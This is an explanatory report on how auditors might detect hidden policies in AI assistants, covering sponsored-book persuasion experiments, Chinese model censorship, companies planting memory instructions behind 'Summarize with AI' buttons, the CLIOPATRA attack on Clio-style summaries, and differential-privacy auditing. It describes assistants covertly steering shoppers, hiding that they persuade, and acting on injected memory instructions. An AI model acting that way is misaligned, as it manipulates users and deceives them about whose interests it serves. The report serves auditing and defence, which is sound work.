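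On average, switching to Chinese moved the post-trained models 0.20 points further than the base models. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 66% of the time. The study provides no good evidence that post-training strengthens the effect of language, but with only seven model families, it can't rule that out. The count fell from seven to five partly because post-trained Qwen was already so favorable to China in English that it had little room to move.

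*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to imitate the post-trained version's internal activity on harmless text, then looked for topics on which the two versions still differed. Politically sensitive topics about China stood out more than any other group. They didn't stand out at all in the same test on two versions of Llama 2.

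This suggests that Qwen's post-training changed how it handles these topics. The researchers don't claim that anyone intended the change, because post-training can have side effects, as it did with ChatGPT's goblins. Outsiders can't run such tests on models like ChatGPT or Claude, whose weights are private.

In China's case, some evidence of intent comes from outside the models. Pan and Xu quote a report on a 2025 campaign in which the Chinese internet regulator credits companies such as 360 with improving how accurately their systems block politically sensitive content. The report leaves little doubt that some companies restrict answers to satisfy the government, but it doesn't show how much of any particular model's behavior this explains.

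The same report credits BaiChuan with abandoning "questionable data sources" and adopting strict standards for collecting web pages. A rule can therefore shape a model through the choice of training text. If a developer removes forbidden subjects before training, the base model will already have the slant, and comparing it with the post-trained version would wrongly suggest that no rule was involved.

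## Sponsored products and steered recommendations

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly instructed shopping assistants to promote certain books, so they knew which recommendations to suspect and could measure the effect on shoppers. Researchers who study Chinese models, by contrast, have to infer from the answers whether anyone wrote a rule for the models to follow.

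### Two experiments with sponsored books

The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each browsed a catalog of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. One group used an ordinary search page, and the others talked with an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Whenever the assistant searched the catalog, it received the five best matches, and the software picked one at random to be sponsored. On the search page, two books in every ten were sponsored. In either case, someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

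The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book, and how often they later reported noticing any bias:

| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|
| The search page listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| The assistant listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| The assistant had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
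| It had instructions to persuade, and users saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| It had instructions to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 14.6% |

Listing the sponsored books first had little effect by itself, and the 4.4-point difference between the search page and the neutral assistant could easily be due to chance. The rate more than doubled when the assistant was instructed to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they carried out that instruction.

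The rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be chance. The margin of error runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so labels may still help. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labels about two weeks after the unlabeled version, on newly recruited people. Even among people who had read the warning, more than half chose a book the assistant was promoting.

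Hiding the persuasion cut its effect by about half, from 41 to 21 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance, but few people noticed it. Bias was reported by 14.6% of people exposed to hidden persuasion and 10.7% of those given neutral descriptions. A single person's report of bias is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with hidden persuasion as with neutral descriptions.

Reports that name a product are more useful. When people in the covert group said which books the assistant had favored, on average 68% of the books they named were sponsored. In the group with neutral descriptions, where sponsored books still came first, the figure was 38%.

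The stakes in these experiments were low. Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and in every group more than 60% did. Salvi and colleagues point out that people with a persuasive assistant kept their books at least as often as other participants, which suggests that they wanted the books. But people might be harder to steer when they are spending their own money on a laptop or a pension.

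### Differences in the descriptions

The researchers also compared how the assistant described sponsored and unsponsored books within the same conversation. Without an instruction to persuade, the descriptions were almost the same in length and style. When instructed to persuade, the assistant wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about unsponsored ones. It used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, and added caveats or warnings 55 points more often for unsponsored ones. When it was hiding the persuasion, the difference in length shrank to 29 words and the difference in caveats to 38 points.

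A shopper can't tell from a single conversation whether a book deserves its warm description, but an auditor with many conversations and the list of sponsored books can compare how warmly the assistant describes sponsored and other books on average.

Without the list, the auditor would have much more trouble. The software picked the sponsored books at random for each participant, so the assistant might praise a novel to one person and play it down to the next. Someone who pooled the conversations and counted recommendations by title would find no trace of the sponsorship, because every title was equally likely to be sponsored whenever it appeared. A company that auctioned promotion separately in each conversation could hide a policy in much the same way. Uneven descriptions within an answer would be only a weak clue, since an honest adviser also has more to say about a favorite book.

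### What random sponsorship reveals

The random draw also helps an auditor because it makes sponsored books, on average, as good, as famous and as well suited to the reader as the rest. If the assistant recommends them more often, better quality could be the reason only if the draw happened to pick better books, and the auditor can calculate how unlikely that would be.

Take an invented shop with 1,000 products, of which 400 have high ratings. A fair assistant recommends 50% of the highly rated products and 10% of the others. The shop has 200 sponsored products. If it picked them at random, about 80 of them have high ratings, the same 40% as in the whole shop. If companies paid to be sponsors, suppose that 160 do, because successful companies can afford more advertising. The table shows what an auditor would count:

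| Sponsors and assistant | Sponsored products recommended | Other products recommended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sponsors, fair assistant | 52 of 200 (26%) | 208 of 800 (26%) | 0 points |
| Random sponsors, steered assistant | 92 of 200 (46%) | 208 of 800 (26%) | 20 points |
| Paying sponsors, fair assistant | 84 of 200 (42%) | 176 of 800 (22%) | 20 points |

When sponsors are chosen at random, the 20-point gap reveals the steering, because chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries. But the same gap appears with paying sponsors even when nobody has steered the assistant.

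The auditor could correct for this by comparing only products with similar ratings. The fair assistant recommends half of the highly rated products and a tenth of the rest, whether or not they are sponsored, so the gap would disappear. But the correction works only because nothing except ratings affects the fair assistant's recommendations in this invented shop.

### Quality, fame and web coverage

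Real products also differ in price, fame and how much people have written about them. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) attempts to separate some of these influences. In its 14,395 trials, ratings, prices and reviews accounted for 82.4% of the variation in how models ranked products, list position for 6.5%, and brand for 1.2%. These shares depend on how much the products in the trials differed, so they could be quite different in a real shop. Brand mattered most for products of middling quality, where it worked as a tiebreaker.

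A paid preference would be hardest to recognize when the products are similar, since a model may choose the famous brand without any payment. Auditors could give the assistant identical product descriptions and swap the brand names at random. This would remove differences in quality, but not the effect of brand reputations the model learned in training.

The order of the options also affects which one a model recommends. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), researchers showed models their own earlier car recommendation and a car from a community's list, in both orders. In 94 of 367 trials, the model picked the first car listed in both orders. A shop that puts sponsors at the top of its search results could therefore influence an assistant without giving it any instruction.

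Web coverage may be the hardest influence to measure, because assistants read different pages. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini the same shopping questions and found that, on average, both assistants displayed only 5.4% of the same websites as sources. Business agreements can affect what an assistant reads. OpenAI, for example, has an agreement to use articles from Axel Springer, which owns Business Insider. A brand that Business Insider often praises might benefit from that agreement even if nobody at either company meant to promote it.

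OpenAI also sells advertising in ChatGPT, which it expanded to 31 European markets in August 2026. Selling ads gives a company a motive to favor advertisers in its answers, even though an openly labeled ad is not itself a hidden policy. To show that it wasn't favoring them, a company could recreate the random comparison by switching off each advertiser's campaign in a random half of conversations and checking whether the assistant's own recommendations changed. The product, its reputation and its press coverage would be the same in both halves.

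### How much recommendations vary by chance

Recommendations also vary when the same question is repeated under the same conditions. The largest of these 2026 studies of repeated questions is *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026). In July 2026, the researchers sent each of 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity (an AI search service) 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, which produced 60,000 responses. All the questions called for a list, and 40 of them were about products.

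Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. Suppose that auditors ask an assistant for the best phone once before a rumored sponsorship deal and once after it, and the first phone on the list has changed. Even if such a deal were certain to change the first item, the likelihood ratio would be only

1 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 3

A change in the assistant's first recommendation would be stronger evidence of steering if the new first item were the rumored sponsor's phone. How much stronger depends on how often the assistant listed that phone first before the deal, and one earlier answer isn't enough to estimate that.

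The number of repetitions needed depends on how far the leading item is ahead of the runner-up. In about seven cases out of ten, the item most often listed first led by at least 40 percentage points, and eight repetitions almost always identified it. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight repetitions identified it only about half the time, and 25 repetitions only 60% of the time. An auditor should therefore compare how often each product comes first instead of looking for a single winner.

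Assistants can also disagree consistently for no obvious commercial reason. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time. Perplexity never mentioned it and named the same three other sports in all 100 answers. For 14 of the 200 questions, one assistant put an item first at least 80% of the time while another never listed it. Many people would suspect a commercial deal if they saw the same pattern in phone recommendations.

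Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues focused on shopping. In September 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results) 117 questions written by real people, three times each. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of products in both divided by the number in at least one. For example, two lists of five products that share two have an overlap of 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.

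Repeated answers had an average overlap of 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as from those of AI Overviews.

The services differed more clearly in the tone of their recommendations. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick," in 79% of the answers that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. If auditors suddenly saw Gemini using such phrases in most of its answers, they could be fairly sure that something had changed, but they would still have to find out whether the picks favored anyone.

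### Preferences planted by outsiders

A company that doesn't control the assistant may also try to bias its recommendations. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found that companies, including one that sold security products, had planted instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Someone who clicked one of these buttons asked the assistant for a summary and unknowingly told it to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source.

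The instructions used similar phrases, such as "remember" and "in future conversations," and Microsoft traced the technique to freely available tools that businesses can add to their websites. The similar wording therefore pointed to a common origin, but the 31 companies had no common plan, since each was promoting itself.

Microsoft doesn't report how often the instructions changed a recommendation. It found that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behavior no longer occurred after it added protections to its assistant, Copilot. The 50 attempts are good evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants, but not that they are succeeding.

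Checking which accounts show a preference can help auditors tell who introduced it. A planted memory affects only the people who clicked, and should stop affecting them once they delete it. A preference in the system prompt or the model's weights should also appear in a new account with no memories. Testing only new accounts would therefore miss preferences planted in memory. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, for example, started a fresh, logged-out session for every question to ChatGPT and Gemini, which suited their purpose but meant that no stored memory could affect the answers.

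### Suspicious wording and changed beliefs

Auditors who find wording that looks manipulative may want to know whether it worked. In the basic income experiment, a hidden instruction changed an assistant's wording but barely moved opinions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection between wording and opinion change more directly, using a collection of conversations called PUPPET.

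The 1,035 participants from the United States and Britain each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Depending on the conversation, the model had a harmful hidden goal (such as encouraging unnecessary spending), a benign one (such as pointing out cheaper options), or none. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

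The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception or persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (−0.05 to 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.137, which would explain only about 2% of the variation (0.137² ≈ 0.019).

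The ratings may be part of the problem. The median change was close to zero, and people rarely give the same rating twice, so some of the measured change was probably noise that no detector could predict. Shen and colleagues also stress that the detectors may still recognize manipulative tactics, which is their purpose.

Four language models did better when asked to predict each participant's final rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. This task was easier in one respect, because the models were also given the participant's first rating. Someone who starts at 95 can't move up much, so a model could make a reasonable guess without understanding the conversation. The models were also poorly calibrated. GPT-4o underestimated the average change, while Gemini and Llama overestimated it.

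*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, also found that manipulative wording is an unreliable guide to influence. It recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, many of whom discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, the model was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics, and in another it had a covert goal without that instruction. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behavior.

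The book experiments had a similar mismatch. Assistants instructed to persuade praised sponsored books lavishly in nearly every conversation, but the amount of praise was not significantly related to whether people chose one, possibly because it varied so little. Caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them were better predictors of their choices. Salvi and colleagues caution that these are only correlations, because the assistants chose their tactics to suit each conversation.

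An auditor searching for lavish praise would therefore find this policy easily but learn little about how many choices it had changed. To measure that, the auditor would need a record of what people chose and would have to compare those choices with those of similar people whose assistant had no instruction to persuade them.

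## Clio and Urania: studying conversations in bulk while protecting privacy

The company that runs an assistant holds the conversations an auditor would most like to read, but few users would want a stranger reading about their illnesses, debts and quarrels. An aggregate audit tries to protect users' privacy by examining many conversations and reporting only group-level results. Anthropic and Google have each built a system that could support such an audit, although neither company designed its system to look for hidden policies. Anthropic's Clio relies on language models to leave out private details, while Google's Urania adds random noise to provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

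### How Clio works

Suppose a nurse in a small Vermont village tells Claude that her divorce has left her short of money, and asks which cheap laptop would do for an accounting course. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that would turn this conversation into a statistic. A language model first answers a fixed question about the conversation, such as what task the user wants done. It has instructions to leave out private details, so the answer might be "choose an inexpensive laptop for a student." Clio can record several features of each conversation this way, and it computes simple ones, such as the number of messages, without a model.

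The system then turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. It drops any cluster that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations. For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. Finally, a model checks the summaries for private information and removes any cluster where it finds some. The analyst sees only a tree of broader and narrower topics, with entries such as "Help choosing affordable laptops" and a count of conversations for each.

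When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew, it recovered the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford one every week.

Anthropic also uses Clio to catch people who break its rules. For this purpose, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the last check so that a few authorized employees can trace the results to accounts. In one such run, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they pointed to a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. That coordination was among users and showed in their requests, whereas a hidden policy would show in the assistant's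 answers.

### What a persuasion audit would have to record

A summary of the user's task discards almost everything that an audit for hidden persuasion needs. Suppose that 10,000 people ask an assistant for help choosing a laptop in March, and another 10,000 do so in April, after the operator has told it to favor one brand. A system that records only tasks would report 10,000 conversations about choosing laptops in each month. To notice the change, it would have to record what the assistant did:

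| Feature | What to ask or count | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Which product did the assistant favor, if any? | Paid promotion |
| Stance | How favorable was the answer to the policy or politician? | A political lean |
| Unprompted subject | Did the assistant raise something the user hadn't? | An instruction like the one behind Grok's remarks about South Africa |
| Recurring phrase | How many users received the same sequence of words? | A script or slogan |

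Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights, can already record most of these. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside teams wrote their own questions, and Claude answered each team's questions for about 250,000 conversations. A team at Oxford asked how both Claude and users behaved, and found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed and to be more positive when it was warm.

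The results depend heavily on how researchers word the questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude is asked to find a fault in every conversation, it will, so researchers should allow an answer such as "nothing notable." The teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. But people use WildChat more casually than they use Claude, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations, where such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the text.

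Even a low error rate matters if a policy affects few answers. If the model wrongly labels 1% of 250,000 conversations as promoting a brand, it creates 2,500 false reports, while a real policy that affects 0.2% of conversations adds only 500. An auditor could still find the policy by comparing two months if the error rate stayed the same. Using the assistant's own model to label its answers is also risky because a model with a political lean may well label answers with the same lean as neutral.

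Recurring phrases are the hardest feature to report, because distinctive wording can also identify people. Anthropic asked a lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the trial's clusters. The lab couldn't, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the project's characteristic phrases had carried over into the cluster's description. Anthropic now plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrasing and to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. These changes would protect users but would also make a script harder to find.

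### How private details leak

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured the danger of quoting from conversations. Mehta planted unique strings, such as made-up email addresses, in artificial conversations, sorted 3,000 of these conversations into clusters, and produced summaries that quoted examples from each cluster. The summaries revealed at least one planted string from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. But only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, so the risk to any one person was much lower than the risk that a summary would expose somebody.

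Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or a planted string. No planted strings leaked after that, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The result is limited evidence of privacy protection because the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings. They would not have caught an identifying phrase like "the only midwife on the island."

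A minimum cluster size also protects people only if the other conversations in the cluster are genuine. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studies an attacker who knows a few facts about someone and submits many fake chats written to land in the same cluster as that person's real one. The fake chats bring the cluster up to the minimum size and cause the models to put the person's private details in the summary.

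The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio that they had built, not Anthropic's service. They hid 100 artificial medical chats, one at a time, among 1,000 real chats from WildChat. With Claude models running the copy, an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom correctly named the disease for 39 of the 100 targets. Guessing from those facts alone worked for 22, so Clio's summaries accounted for less than half of the successes. But an attacker who answered only when a summary revealed the disease could answer for 17 targets and was right about all of them. In a related test with several families of models, Clio's last check flagged none of 163 summaries that revealed a target's disease.

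The attack worked much less often on larger collections. Among 100,000 chats, an attacker who knew five symptoms could still extract the disease with certainty for 2% of targets.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but its appendix describes planting chats as too difficult to be worth the reward, because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations or what it was about, and most of the fake chats would never enter the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information. The work at Imperial College doesn't settle the dispute, because the lab received finished clusters, which new chats couldn't alter.

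### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one conversation, no matter what an attacker already knows or how many fake chats they submit. Take two collections that are identical except that one of them contains an extra conversation. A method satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results E,

P(E | with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(E | without it) + δ

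and the same is true with the two collections swapped.

If δ (delta) is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as probable with the conversation as without it (a limit on the likelihood ratio). When ε (epsilon) is 1, the limit is about 2.7, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a certain conversation was in the collection could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result. When ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000, which gives very little protection. Delta allows for rare results that exceed the limit, and it should be tiny, such as one in 100 million.

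The usual way to meet this definition is to add random noise to counts. If one person can change a count by at most 1, noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. This distribution is symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero. When ε is 1, the noise is usually no more than 2 or 3 in either direction, which conceals one person but makes no practical difference to a count of 5,000.

### How Urania works

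*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a simplified version of Clio that adds noise to protect privacy. As in Clio, a model summarizes each conversation and the system turns the summaries into embeddings. A private clustering algorithm then calculates the cluster centers with added noise, so that no single conversation has much influence on them. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest center, adds noise to the size of every cluster, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small.

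Urania samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. Another model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone. This model never receives the conversations, so it can't quote them, even if an attacker has hidden instructions in them.

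The noise came at a high price when Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats. They measured how many of the topics in the ordinary summaries also appeared in the private ones. Each noisy step has its own epsilon, and the total is the sum of these:

| Total epsilon | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

Even the strictest of these settings allows a likelihood ratio of up to about 150, and it loses more than 90% of topics. The losses may also be uneven. When the total dropped from 17 to 14, the number of summaries fell by only 11%, but the share of topics recovered fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. If it leaves out unusual ones, an audit could miss a policy aimed at a minority.

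A language model that compared the two kinds of summary preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their usefulness. When a model scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The ordinary system put it under "Russian Language Support and Communication," while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology."

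Urania resists the CLIOPATRA attack better than Clio. Annamalai and colleagues tried the attack on a version of Urania whose keywords were disease names, which made the attacker's task easy. With Claude models and an epsilon of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. An epsilon of 25 provides almost no formal privacy guarantee, but even noise this weak can disrupt an attack in practice.

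### Image requests in Gemini

With millions of conversations, a system can add far more noise relative to each person's contribution. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to describe 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people had asked Google's Gemini to create or edit images. It reported about 800 clusters, after dropping those with fewer than 50 conversations, and 21 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user wanted to remove a person from a picture. All the published statistics together had an epsilon of at most 0.04 and a delta of zero, which limits the likelihood ratio to about 1.04.

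This guarantee is much stronger than in the earlier tests, but it covers one conversation at a time. For someone with 100 conversations in the collection, the combined epsilon could reach 4, which allows a ratio of about 55. Liu and colleagues list user-level protection as an unsolved problem for Urania.

The researchers also counted how often users mentioned each of the 200 artists people most often looked up on Google, and Rembrandt came first. An auditor could count suspected slogans in an assistant's answers the same way. But Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept only the social media clusters that matched trends they had already found in the press and elsewhere. A search restricted in that way would miss a slogan nobody had suspected.

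### Asking about combinations of features

An auditor often needs to know how features go together, for example whether an assistant recommends a certain bank more often to retired people. Cluster summaries rarely show this. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, built with differential privacy, that starts from the analyst's questions. One model identifies the features the questions involve, and another sorts each conversation into categories for every feature. Some categories come from the data, and a model suggests others from general knowledge because noise can hide rare ones. SHIP then releases a table of artificial records whose statistics resemble those of the real records, and analysts can keep querying the table without further loss of privacy.

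With an epsilon of 1, another model answered 63% of targeted questions about WildChat correctly from SHIP's table and 6% from Urania's summaries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Urania, which was designed for exploring data rather than answering specific questions. A simpler method that sorts conversations into one level of categories reached 45%, so using categories at all accounts for much of the improvement. SHIP did slightly worse with an epsilon of 10 than with 1, which suggests that noise was not its main source of error.

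Chen and colleagues report that SHIP loses long sequences, such as the order in which a conversation covers several topics. An assistant that gradually led people from gardening to immigration might therefore go undetected, even if each step appeared separately in the table.

### How many people must receive a phrase

None of these studies searched for phrases that an assistant repeats across conversations, but auditors could adapt a standard method for publishing words from a dataset while protecting privacy. They would count how many users received each phrase, add noise to the count, and publish the phrase only if the noisy count exceeded a threshold. Without the threshold, publishing a phrase that only one person had received would reveal that the person was in the data.

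Suppose that each user can contribute up to k different phrases. One person can then affect k counts at once, so each count needs k times as much noise. With Laplace noise of scale k/ε, a simple threshold is

T = 1 + (k ÷ ε) × ln(k ÷ 2δ)

This keeps the chance of publishing any phrase that only one person received to δ or less, even if all k of that person's phrases are unique. Take an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in 100 million. If each user contributes one phrase,

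T = 1 + ln(50,000,000) ≈ 19

and if each user contributes 100,

T = 1 + 100 × ln(5,000,000,000) ≈ 2,200

The table shows the chance that the method publishes a phrase, depending on how many users contributed it:

| Users who contributed the phrase | One phrase per user | 100 phrases per user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008% | Almost zero |
| 19 | 62% | Almost zero |
| 40 | Almost 100% | About 1 in 7 billion |
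| 2,300 | Almost 100% | 74% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 99.98% |

A phrase that reached 40 users is almost certain to appear if each user contributes one phrase, but has practically no chance if each contributes 100. Urania's method for choosing keywords needs fewer users per phrase because its noise has a fixed maximum. By Liu and colleagues' formula, a phrase would need about 19 users if each contributes one phrase and about 1,770 if each contributes 100. Reducing the number of phrases per user therefore helps much more than using a better kind of noise.

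However, taking only one phrase from each user may miss the one that matters. A 300-word answer contains 296 five-word sequences. If 40 people each received such an answer containing the same five-word slogan, and each contributed one sequence at random, there is an 87% chance that nobody would contribute the slogan. Taking 100 sequences from each person would raise the slogan's count to about 14, still far below the threshold of 2,200.

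Auditors who already suspect a particular phrase can avoid this problem. If they choose the phrase before looking at the data, its appearance in the results reveals nothing about any user, so they need no threshold. With an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a count of 40 users is easy to detect. If they test 100 phrases at once, and one user might have received all of them, the standard deviation rises to about 141, which is too much noise to detect 40 users. A short list of suspected phrases, drawn from leaked instructions or users' complaints, is therefore far more useful than a long one.

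### Which policies remain visible

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the collection, so policies that apply to everyone are relatively easy to find. Suppose an assistant puts a slogan in half of its answers on a topic that accounts for 1% of conversations. Among a million users with one conversation each, 5,000 would receive it. If the method takes 100 phrases from each user and always includes the slogan when it appears, the slogan's count would be more than twice the threshold. With ten million users, the count would rise to 50,000 while the noise stayed the same.

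A policy aimed at 40 journalists would still produce a count of 40, however many other people's conversations the auditors added. Protecting the journalists' privacy conflicts with detecting the policy, because the evidence is what the assistant told this small group. The auditors could ask the journalists for permission to read their conversations, but they would first have to suspect that someone was targeting journalists.

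Other groups are small only because the sample is small. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. That is at most about 25 conversations in the sample, so a system with the Gemini study's minimum of 50 would drop them. A sample 100 times as large could contain up to about 2,500, enough to examine how the assistant answered.

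Clio and Urania suit different stages of an audit. Clio's detailed summaries are better for noticing something unexpected, such as an assistant suddenly mentioning goblins often, but its privacy protection depends on models following instructions and on nobody attacking the system. Urania's noisy counts are better for testing a specific suspicion about a widespread policy, because the noise barely affects large counts and auditors can safely publish the results. Neither approach can show that an assistant has no hidden policy. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent and isn't useful for finding rare ones, and Urania's noise makes rare patterns even harder to detect.

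### When the operator is the suspect

Both systems protect users from people who read the results, but not from the operator, which already has the conversations. They also don't protect an auditor from a dishonest operator, which could leave out incriminating conversations, choose a labeling model that fails to detect the policy, or change the results before handing them over.

Although Anthropic cooperated with outside researchers in its trial, they still had to trust the company. Its employees reviewed every cluster before sharing it, and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. Anthropic says it withheld descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards, and it told the researchers why it had made each change. These precautions are sensible, but a company with something to hide could offer the same explanation. The trial also excluded business customers,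 so it could not have revealed a policy that applied only to them.

Differential privacy makes one kind of tampering easier to detect, because the expected size of the noise is public. Suppose auditors secretly have 500 test accounts ask about a product that doesn't exist. If the operator counts every account that mentioned the product and adds noise with an epsilon of 1, the published figure should almost always fall within 10 of 500. A figure of 430 would mean the operator had left some accounts out. A figure of 498 would show only that the operator had counted the test accounts, because it might have recognized them as tests and still left out real accounts.

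Chen and colleagues also mention a Google system that runs the labeling model in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to keep a computation hidden even from the machine's owner. Outsiders can use such hardware to confirm which program processed the conversations, but not whether the operator supplied all of them. To check that, an auditor would also need a legal right, or the company's permission, to inspect the records the conversations came from.

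## What outside auditors can obtain

Outside auditors can question an assistant from their own accounts, ask users to donate chats, search public collections of conversations, or read the system prompts that some companies publish. They can't search a company's conversation records or rerun its model with a suspected instruction removed. Each source available to them would miss certain hidden policies, and so far the law does little to make up for that.

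### Test accounts

An auditor with a test account controls every word the assistant receives and can repeat a question as often as needed. Many researchers send their questions through an API because it is faster and cheaper than using the app, but the answers may differ from what app users see.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on their chat websites and through the closest matching APIs. Between March and May 2026, the study used 11 paid accounts to run the same questions from nine standard tests both ways. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model takes the user's side in a dispute whichever side the user is on. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better on it through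 the API, so an auditor who used only the API would have thought it much less sycophantic than the version people were using.

The researchers couldn't confirm that the website and the API were running exactly the same model, so the gap isn't evidence of a hidden policy. They also switched memory off and started a new chat for every question, which made the comparison cleaner but would hide any tilt that depends on what an assistant knows about the user. All the accounts were paid, so the study would also have missed a policy that applied only to free users.

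*FORGETMENOT* (2026) studied memory using synthetic accounts on five commercial assistants, each tested under three memory settings. The researchers had to automate the assistants' websites because the APIs had no long-term memory. A person logged in to each account and completed the bot checks, and Replika accepted text only if the program typed it character by character. An invented history may still differ from a real person's. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions can give different answers from a model with no information about the user.

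Auditors also have to work slowly. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the companies' bot detection. At that pace, collecting the 2,000 to 3,000 answers needed to check 100 topics would take about two days. A company's terms of service may also forbid automated questioning, and a dishonest company could try to recognize the test accounts and give them answers without the coordinated persuasion.

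If auditors have to use an API, *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends that they first question the real chatbot by hand on a small scale to check that the API version behaves similarly.

### Donated conversations

Real users' chats reflect their memories, their habits and whatever instructions the company applied to them. In the European Union, people have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect ChatGPT histories from volunteers. The files contain both sides of each conversation, with the date and the model used, so an auditor could see when a phrase first appeared and in whose chats. The study doesn't list the system prompt among the files' contents.

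Most people don't donate their chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study of 2,884 people who used ChatGPT regularly and had experience of paid online research. Only 767 of them (27%) had finished that study and donated their histories, and 425 of those donors took part when researchers contacted them again.

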